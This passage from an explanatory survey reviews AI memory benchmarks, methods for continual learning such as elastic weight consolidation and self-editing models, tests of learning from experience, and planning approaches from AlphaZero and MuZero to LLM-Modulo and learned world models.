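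*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong. It also objects that questions whose answers must be inferred, such as "Middle-class or wealthy", mix reasoning with memory. Even so, LoCoMo and LongMemEval together accounted for 62% of benchmark use across the 52 memory systems surveyed in *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

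LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They cover simple recall, combining information from several sessions, changed facts, dates, and recognising when the history contains no answer. The user often reveals facts incidentally, for example by asking about insurance for a new car. Histories are about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the longer one. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions when given the whole standard history and 87.0% when given only the relevant sessions, so most of its errors came from having to find those sessions in the full history.

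MemoryAgentBench, by Hu and colleagues, has 2,071 questions and gives the system the text piece by piece. It tests retrieval, learning from examples, understanding of long texts and "selective forgetting", in which later facts contradict earlier ones. BEAM, by Tavakoli and colleagues, has 2,000 questions on 100 generated conversations of up to 10 million tokens.

The table compares the best memory system in each study with the same model reading the whole history. When the history was too long, the model received only the most recent part. *User as Code* (2026) supplies the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than the others.

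| Test and length in tokens | Model | Whole history | Best memory system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, 115,000 | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6% | 87.5% (RAW-RAG) | Bao and colleagues |
| LongMemEval, 115,000 | Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 84.8% (MemMachine) | *User as Code* |
| MemoryAgentBench, 103,000 to 1.44 million | GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 41.6% (HippoRAG-v2) | Hu and colleagues |
| BEAM, 1 million | Llama 4 Maverick | 25.9% | 33.6% (LIGHT) | Tavakoli and colleagues |
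| BEAM, 10 million | Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4% | 26.6% (LIGHT) | Tavakoli and colleagues |

A memory system helps most when the model is weak at using long inputs or the history doesn't fit in its context window. On LongMemEval, a newer model did as well without one. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) concludes from this that neither LongMemEval nor BEAM can distinguish a memory system from a large enough context window. Retrieval still has a practical advantage, since RAW-RAG gives the model about 4,000 tokens per question instead of 115,000.

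In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini achieved the highest overall score on MemoryAgentBench, 60.6%, without any memory system. Every kind of system did poorly with contradictory facts. None scored above 28% on questions that required combining several of these facts, although the instructions said that newer facts had higher serial numbers. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% on such questions with 6,000 tokens of text but 14% with 32,000. No model scored above 5.3% on BEAM's questions about contradictory statements.

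Small differences in score between memory systems are weak evidence that one is better. On MemoryAgentBench, Hu and colleagues report 21.1% for Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini, while Bao and colleagues report 41.3% for the same combination, presumably because the two groups configured it differently. Answer accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether the stored record is correct. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) notes that a capable model can compensate for a wrong entry, and that a correct entry can be hard to retrieve.

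### When remembering has to change an action

An office manager who orders desks for Quay Lane needs them delivered there more than she needs a system that can recite the address. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a test that evaluates an agent by the final state of a simulated world. Its harder tasks check whether the agent acts on the latest value of a fact that has changed.

The MemoryArena benchmark has 701 tasks, which average about seven linked parts and 57 actions. In one task, an agent buys a television and, in a later session, has to choose a stand that fits it. Other tasks involve group travel, web searches with accumulating conditions, and long derivations in mathematics and physics. Using the same small GPT-5 model throughout, He and colleagues report an average success rate of 20% with embedding retrieval, 16% with the whole history in the context window, and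 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems.

These averages give five categories equal weight, so 20 physics problems count as much as 270 travel plans. If every task counted equally, the success rates would be about 10% for embedding retrieval and 5% for the whole history. Most of that difference comes from web search, where histories average over 120,000 tokens. Embedding retrieval succeeded in 23% of those tasks, compared with 6% for the whole history.

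Every method scored zero on travel planning. Memory alone can't explain this, because each traveller's itinerary has 30 slots with constraints that depend on other people's choices. He and colleagues found that agents sometimes lacked the necessary information and sometimes had it but failed to use it.

Retrieving more memories can make an agent's actions worse. Huang and colleagues compared 11 ways of storing memory and found that none was best everywhere. Retrieving more entries helped with questions about past conversations but hurt performance in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In the one model they examined more closely, attention moved from the current situation to the retrieved text.

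Sometimes an agent has to remember something without being asked, like the cleaning contract on day 14. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) handles this with a second agent that monitors the first and inserts reminders. In one airline task, a reminder of the company's rules stopped the first agent from making a forbidden change to a basic-economy booking.

### Whether a searchable record is memory

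Hu and colleagues define memory as a compressed and distilled representation of the past that contains selected details and often new inferences. By that definition, a verbatim archive with a search function isn't memory, even if it scores well on memory tests.

People rely on notes too, and Tavakoli and colleagues modelled LIGHT's scratchpad on this habit. If the office manager checks her diary for the date to return the keys, she has still kept track of it. Burnell and colleagues' definition requires only that a system store information and retrieve it over time, which a searchable archive does.

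But the manager also knows things she never wrote down. After several moves she expects internet providers to be late, and she reads her diary with that in mind. A model with fixed weights starts every session with the same general knowledge and must get everything else from the retrieved text. Retrieved examples can make up for some of this missing experience. On the tasks in MemoryAgentBench that require learning from examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.5% with a simple keyword search and 48.6% with as much of the history as fitted in its window. The gap was wider on tasks that require understanding long texts, where the model scored 46.2% with the history in its window and at most 37.3% with retrieval.

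The objection therefore fails for facts, which a record can preserve better than a person would. It is stronger for skill and judgement, which tests of recall hardly measure. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact someone stated in the conversation, never a pattern in their behaviour. Someone who defines general AI by efficient learning, as Chollet does, would want to know whether an agent handles its eleventh office move better than its first, which LongMemEval doesn't measure.

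## Learning that changes the model itself

An agent could handle its eleventh office move better than its first because it has better notes, or because the model itself has changed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in professional jobs, covers both cases with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for what the harness stores outside them, e for new experience and U for the procedure that learns from it. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills in this way without losing old ones. In most deployed systems, only s changes. Developers adjust the weights in large batches before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. If the office manager complains on day 9 that the system was too soft on the internet provider, the system may save her remark in a note file, but the model doesn't change.

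There are practical reasons not to let a deployed model keep learning. Giving each customer a separate copy of a model the size of Llama 3 70B would take 140 GB per copy at 2 bytes per weight. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that companies trust a model partly because its behavior stays the same from day to day. A model that kept learning might behave differently for each user, which would make it harder to secure. The technical obstacle is that new training tends to damage what the model already knows.

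### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a developer trains a model further on only the firm's emails. Each step changes the weights to make the emails more probable. The model also uses many of those weights for chemistry and French, but the training data contain neither, so the calculation doesn't account for damage to those abilities. Researchers call the resulting abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting. They first described it in small networks in 1989, and according to Transformer, it is just as inevitable in large language models.

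In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a fixed random order, then moved on to a second order and a third. Every order is equally hard but needs its own solution. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first order dropped as soon as training on the second began, and kept dropping.

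The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that the weights have to suit both. It works well, but the stored data grows with the number of tasks, and a firm that downloads an open model usually doesn't have the original training data. Some versions of replay therefore have the model generate substitutes. Other methods add new capacity for each skill, or limit how much important weights can change.

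### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the last approach and cited research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and erasing them erases the skill. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects a network's important weights in a similar way. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

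L_B is the error on task B, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A. Fᵢ is an estimate of how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The penalty acts like springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A. F comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. Near the best solution for task A, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the error, so a high value means even a small change to the weight raises that error.

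A network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose both weights equal 1 after task A, with F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 1. Changing them to θ₁ and θ₂ adds an error of ½[8(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²] on task A. The error on task B is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², so any two weights that add up to 4 solve it.

Ordinary training moves both weights equally and ends at (2, 2). With EWC and λ = 0.25, the minimum is where both of these slopes are zero:

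2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4) + 0.25 × 8(θ₁ − 1) = 0

2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4) + 0.25 × 1(θ₂ − 1) = 0

The second weight therefore moves eight times as far as the first, and training ends at (1.2, 2.6).

| Method | Final weights | Error added on task A | Error left on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (2, 2) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | (1.57, 1.57) | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Changing only the second weight | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 |
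| EWC | (1.2, 2.6) | 1.44 | 0.04 |

The equal penalty in the table is just strong enough to protect task A as well as EWC does, but it leaves far more error on task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with the shuffled digits: an equal penalty preserved the first task but hindered learning of the second, while a network trained with EWC learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

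They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, giving it up to one point per game for reaching human level. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below one point out of ten because the agent kept forgetting earlier games. The agent also replayed recent experience and had a few weights reserved for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting.

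In a 2025 replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, and found that it slightly slows new learning. Digit tasks are very different from training a language model, however. For a model with 70 billion weights, storing F and the old weights would take another 280 GB. F also describes only the region near the old solution and treats each weight separately, so it becomes less reliable the further the weights move.

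### Recent methods for updating a model

Several newer methods are designed for language models. They differ mainly in what they train on and which weights they change.

Test-time training uses the input itself as training data. As the model reads a long lease, it predicts each next token, measures its error and adjusts some of its weights before continuing. The weights then hold a compressed version of the text, so the model doesn't have to compare every new token with all the old ones. If the system discards the changes at the end of the session, they are only another form of temporary memory. *Continual Learning Exam* counts the method as continual learning only when useful changes carry over to later work.

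A memory module limits such changes to a small network inside the model. In a simple version, the module M receives a key k and should return the matching value v, and each new pair adjusts it:

M ← M − η ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

Google's Titans is a family of long-term memory modules that learn during use. Each update adjusts a module's weights using the slope of the error with respect to those weights (∇) and a step size (η). The weights stay the same if the module already returns the right value, but a surprising key-value pair causes a large adjustment. The module has limited room, like the fixed table in linear attention, so new entries can displace old ones.

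*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a model called Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. Fast parts follow the immediate text, slower ones pick up stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. This resembles a common account of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex learns slowly from many of them. IBM reports that Hope did better than a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. These are Google's own results, and Goodhart said they don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

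*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training text based on the passage and sometimes settings for the training run.
2. The system trains a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of self-edit that led to better answers more probable.

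On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, accuracy without the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training data that SEAL wrote also worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time. The method takes a lot of computation because the system trains and tests a copy of the model for every candidate self-edit. The 47.0% covers only what the model had just studied, so it doesn't measure what happened to the model's other knowledge. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) applies a shortened version of the loop to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights.

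Sparse updates change very few weights, as in the third row of the table above. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an extreme case from researchers at MIT. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a model with a billion weights, that share would be 160,000. Such a small change probably made the model use knowledge it already had, rather than teaching it much mathematics.

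The same article covers a November 2026 preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited itself without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

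In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. One copy has a worked example in its context window and the other doesn't. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the first copy's. The example's temporary effect then becomes part of the weights. This training is called on-policy because the model learns from text it wrote itself. That text is already fairly probable under the current weights, so the weights should need smaller changes than if the model imitated someone else's writing, and smaller changes should cause less forgetting.

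### What companies have put into use

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would be the year "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Several products released that year do keep information for longer. In *Chatbots to always-on AI*, Shivam describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which continue working after the user leaves. Dots retain context across projects, and Muse remembers details about its user. Both are possible without changing the model's weights, using the kinds of storage described in the previous section.

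The start-up Trajectory changes a model's weights. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's customers connect an open model to their product and collect feedback on its work, which the platform uses to retrain the model automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses it to train models in contract analysis, and the finance company Rogo uses it to train them in valuing businesses. People keep control of the training process. Such retraining is probably closer to on-the-job learning than a longer memory is, but Inc. Russia names customers without reporting measured gains, so it's unclear how much the models improved or forgot.

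### Tests of improvement with experience

A rising score over a series of tasks is not enough to show learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A strong agent can also do well throughout without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues solve this problem by running every agent twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh on each task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the normalised gain as

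gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible reward. If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six areas. In one area, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and it earns a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers such quirks can skip the exploration, at least until a migration halfway through renames the tables. In another area, the agent plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

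The table shows the average gain for three of the models, depending on how the agent kept its experience.

| Model | Full history in the window | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.4 gained as much with Mem0 as with the full history, and on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* it gained slightly more with Mem0 (22.4% against 18.9%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than the full history. Elaborate systems clearly did not guarantee learning, however. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost more than any other system, at $62.80 per run.

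The gains also varied between areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history learned most in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, where it helps to remember transmitters that have temporarily gone silent. It learned little in poker and software repair, and almost nothing in a series of medical studies with misleading correlations. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback had revealed them. Experts judged the hidden patterns in all six areas to be learnable, but Snorkel AI is still working on a human baseline, so no one knows yet how much of the possible gain a person would achieve.

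*Continual Learning Exam* has a more realistic setting but a weaker design. It consists of 120 jobs with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all levels when it could revise its work once after feedback. It completed all five levels in 23.3% of the jobs.

An agent that fails one level automatically fails all the later ones, so the fall in pass rates towards the last level does not by itself show a failure to learn. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the jobs that reached each later level. These rates show no steady trend, and a trend would be hard to interpret because later levels have more grading criteria and only the jobs that went well reach them. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that measuring what agents carry over from one job to the next would take a second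 run that resets their memory before each job.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes such a comparison, with five series of 100 tasks in which agents can write and revise reusable skills. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this type of test to a sequence of machine-learning research projects and lists five other such tests from 2025 and 2026. Most of these tests, however, concern learning with fixed weights.

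### How much practice people and models need

Sample efficiency is the amount of experience needed to reach a given level of skill. It is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it is hard to compare between people and models because they start with very different knowledge. Older game-playing systems needed a great deal of practice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used EWC to preserve an agent's skill at an Atari game only after the agent had seen at least 20 million frames of it, about 93 hours at 60 frames per second. More recently, ARC-AGI-3 compares how many actions people and models need in unfamiliar games.

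Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives people and models the same amount of practice at an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Each gets up to ten playthroughs, and only the better of the last two counts. The score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten take roughly a working week. Thirteen people completed the experiment through a text interface much like the one the models used, and the best human score so far is 21.

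Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do well immediately. In July 2026, the difference was zero or negative for the models it had tested. An outside audit found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two to three.

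Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have also averaged above the human median score, and they have occasionally matched the best people. But a model can achieve a high score by playing well from the start, so its final score is a poor measure of how quickly it learns. Much of Astra's initial success came from a single card that bypasses many of the game's difficulties. The top human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned it.

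The experiment can't establish whether people or models learn faster. Epoch AI measures people's improvement from their first two playthroughs, which they knew would not count, whereas the models' comparison run counted from the beginning. This could make people's gains look larger. Increasing the models' practice from 10 to 18 playthroughs had little effect, so they seem to learn most of what they can early on. The answer also depends on whether experience means only playthroughs or includes earlier training, because a model has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

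### Whether on-the-job learning is the main obstacle

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that it is. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements. He spent about a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as editing transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these jobs passably on the first day but never improved the way his human editors did.

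Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. No instructions, however good, would produce a saxophonist, and Patel thinks much professional skill can't be taught this way either. He accepts that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, a model began making good suggestions for the next one, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He also found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement after compaction, when the session was replaced by a summary that left out the reason for the change.

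He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. If progress stopped in 2025, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* objects that people would build their work around what the models can do, so today's systems could transform the economy without this ability. That may be true, but it is a claim about economic impact, and a system can change many jobs without being able to learn a new one.

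Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes that continual learning is an obstacle. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". Patel asked him about it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his answer as saying that learning within the context window falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and that the lack of a more human kind of learning probably doesn't matter. On this view, broad training beforehand and a long enough context window could together provide most of what people get from learning on the job.

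If an employee reads and writes 10,000 words a day, a window of a million tokens would hold about 65 working days of text, or three months. That is plenty for the office move, but Patel would expect a video editor to know his taste by six months in, and video would take up far more room than text. At Gemini 4 Neon's price for cached input, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day with a full window would cost $150 a day for input alone.

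The tests partly support both sides. In Amodei's favour, the agent with the highest gain on Continual Learning Bench just kept its history in its context window, and models have begun to improve at a board game by taking notes. But even that agent achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, which supports Patel. It did best where success depended on remembering particular facts, and it learned little in poker, which is closer to a skill like playing the saxophone.

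The board game results also weaken a stronger version of the pessimistic argument. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast when general AI will arrive because continual learning shows no measurable progress. It cites the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave current models for long-term memory storage. A rise from no learning to five objectives within a few months is measurable progress, even if it comes from one game and from notes instead of changed weights.

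Neither set of results shows that changing the weights would work better. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that does so, and when the agents failed, they had often drawn the wrong lesson from experience, which retraining could make permanent. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded a company to build continually learning agents, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Even if he is right, an agent cured of it would still have to work out which of the office manager's complaints reflect a general rule and which apply only to this move.

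## How AI systems make plans

Planning requires an agent to work out what each action will make possible or impossible later. Without planning, an agent managing an office move could remember every message about it and still have the desks delivered before the electrician has worked on the floor sockets.

### What a planning problem consists of

A planning problem has four parts. The state describes the situation at one moment, such as which bookings exist and where the desks are. The actions are what the planner can do, and many have preconditions. For example, the electrician can work only while the floor is clear. The effects are the changes each action makes to the state. The goal is a condition the final state must meet, such as forty working desks at the new address by day 21.

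Let T(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s. Starting from s₀, the actions a₁ to aₙ produce the states

s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

The sequence is a valid plan if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and sₙ meets the goal.

Finding a plan can take far longer than checking one. Checking a 10-step plan means applying T ten times, but with 3 choices at each step there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and with 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion. A planner has to ignore most of these sequences without discarding the good ones.

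An AI system planning an office move also can't plan each part separately. If it picks the cheapest electrician, who is free on day 12, and the cheapest delivery slot, on day 10, the desks will arrive first and block the electrician's access to the sockets. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish knowing the actions and their effects from assembling them into a plan that works. A sensible-looking checklist for the move demonstrates only that knowledge. They argue that many claims that language models can plan rest on such checklists, which nobody tried to carry out.

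### Tree search guided by a network

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, plans by building a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position. A neural network steers the search towards promising moves. The input is a position, and the output is a recommended move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each round of the search, called a simulation, into four phases:

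1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position until it reaches one that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates how good the position is and how promising each move from there looks.
4. Backup: the program updates the average value of every move along the path.

The score that decides the selection is

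score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of times it has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

The same rule could choose the first booking in the office move. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, with c = 1.25.

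| First booking | Q | P | Visits | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet line | 0.60 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.088 | 0.688 |
| Electrician | 0.55 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.096 | 0.646 |
| Movers | 0.40 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.625 | 1.025 |

The bonus for the movers is 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 6 = 0.625, so the next simulation tries the movers even though their average value is the lowest. Five visits are too few to rule them out. Their bonus shrinks with each visit, and if the simulations keep returning 0.40, the internet line has the highest score again after eight more visits. When the search ends, the program favours the action with the most visits.

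AlphaZero needs a simulator that applies the rules of the game, and there is no such simulator for removal companies. MuZero, its successor, learns a substitute. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three parts. The first turns observations into a hidden state, the second predicts the next hidden state and reward for a possible action, and the third estimates the value of a state and how promising each action is. Training only requires the hidden state to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it doesn't have to depict the board. In both programs, c grows slowly, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

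MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. In Go, it played as well as a search using a perfect simulator, even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. It also set a new record on 57 Atari games, but more search helped much less there. Its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate. When a model's predictions are wrong, search can choose a plan that fails in the real environment.

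The method also depends on conditions that are common in board games but rare in office work. MuZero treated each action as having one definite result, chose from a fixed list of actions and learned from a numerical score. It trained on 20 billion frames of Atari games, whereas a firm planning an office move has only a handful of moves to learn from.

### Planning in written steps

A reasoning model takes a problem stated in words and writes proposed steps, checks and corrections into its context window before it gives a plan, without building a separate tree. For the office move, it might write down a delivery on day 10, find that the electrician doesn't come until day 12, and look for an earlier appointment. The text records the state, and the model uses its general knowledge to predict each action's effects. The method is very flexible because nobody has to list the actions in advance.

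Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model can't carry out a proper search before it answers, because it spends a constant amount of time on each token, however hard the question. This is a good objection to relying on answers the model gives immediately. A reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem, which gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, although its steps can still be wrong.

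Checking is the weak point, because the model that made a mistake also has to detect it. In one experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at judging colourings than at producing them. Having it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to identify it as correct and replaced it with a wrong one.

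These results predate reasoning models. Kambhampati and colleagues suggested the results might change if models trained on corrections as well as correct answers, but otherwise saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism. The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models comes close to such training, since it encourages rechecking, but it rewards only the final answer, so the model may not be penalized for a wrong step. A plan with a missing precondition may also look fine until someone carries it out.

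### A language model with an outside checker

LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, leaves the checking to other programs. The input is a description of the problem, and the output is a plan that the checkers have accepted. It works in a loop:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. It translates the plan into the format each checker needs, such as a timetable.
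3. The checkers test the plan. Hard checkers look for violations such as an unmet precondition or a double booking, while soft ones judge matters such as style.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
5. The model proposes another plan, until all the hard checkers accept one or the system reaches its limit.

In the office move, a hard checker would report that the desks arrive two days before the electrician, and the model would try again. If the checkers are correct, no accepted plan can break the rules they cover. But the system can only find plans that the model proposes, so it may never find one that passes.

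In Blocks World, a standard planning test about stacking blocks in a required order, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. With feedback from a checker, the share of correct plans rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, feedback raised accuracy only to about 10%. The names made no difference to the checker, but the model could no longer propose plausible plans.

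*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the loop to travel planning with a limit of 10 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues report that this improved results about sixfold, even with the weak model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best earlier methods had achieved 0.7% with that model, so a sixfold improvement is still only about 4%. The system's checkers also came from the rules that the benchmark uses to mark answers, an advantage that a traveller's assistant would lack.

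Someone has to supply equivalent rules for each new job. The rules for checking the office move would need to include that the electrician requires a clear floor, that the lift has a weight limit and that the cleaning contract has a notice period. If one of these facts is missing, the checker will approve a plan that fails. If a job has a complete and accurate description, an ordinary planning program may solve the problem with far less computation, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. The case for their approach is strongest for jobs that are too varied for such a program but still have some rules that software can check.

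### Search and practice inside a learned world model

A world model predicts what an action will lead to. MuZero learned one for each game by playing it. More recent systems learn much of theirs from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses its world model to search for an action each time a robot has to move, while Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 practices in its world model beforehand and then acts without searching.

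V-JEPA 2 first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Parts of each clip were missing, and the model had to predict a representation of the missing part, meaning a set of numbers that describes it, instead of its pixels (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025). It then trained on 62 hours of video of a robot arm to learn how the arm's movements change the scene.

To plan, the system takes the current camera image, the position of the arm and a picture of the goal. It then chooses the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

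E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's position, z and z_goal represent the current and goal images, and P predicts the representation after T actions. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the predicted representation and those in z_goal. The search samples many candidate actions, keeps the best ones and samples new candidates around them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and searches again, so it can correct some of its prediction errors.

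Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared the results with those of Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
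| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo wherever their results differed. But people did much of the planning in the last two tasks, because they gave the robot pictures of the grasped object, the object near its destination and the finished result. The robot spent four steps on the first picture, ten on the second and four on the third. In a timed comparison, the search looked only one action ahead and took 16 seconds per action. Assran and colleagues explain that as sequences get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The system was also so sensitive to camera position that the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

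Dreamer 4 takes on a much longer task, finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer learned to do this by playing the game, and that every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings, with no practice in the game itself. The world model learned to predict the next images from the player's actions, and the agent then practised by reinforcement learning inside these predictions. The result is a policy that picks each action directly from the recent images.

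In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. A comparison agent that started from a general vision and language model and learned by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the world model therefore helped most with the later stages. As with the robot, though, people supplied the outline of the plan, here through a fixed list of prompts that set which item the agent worked on next.

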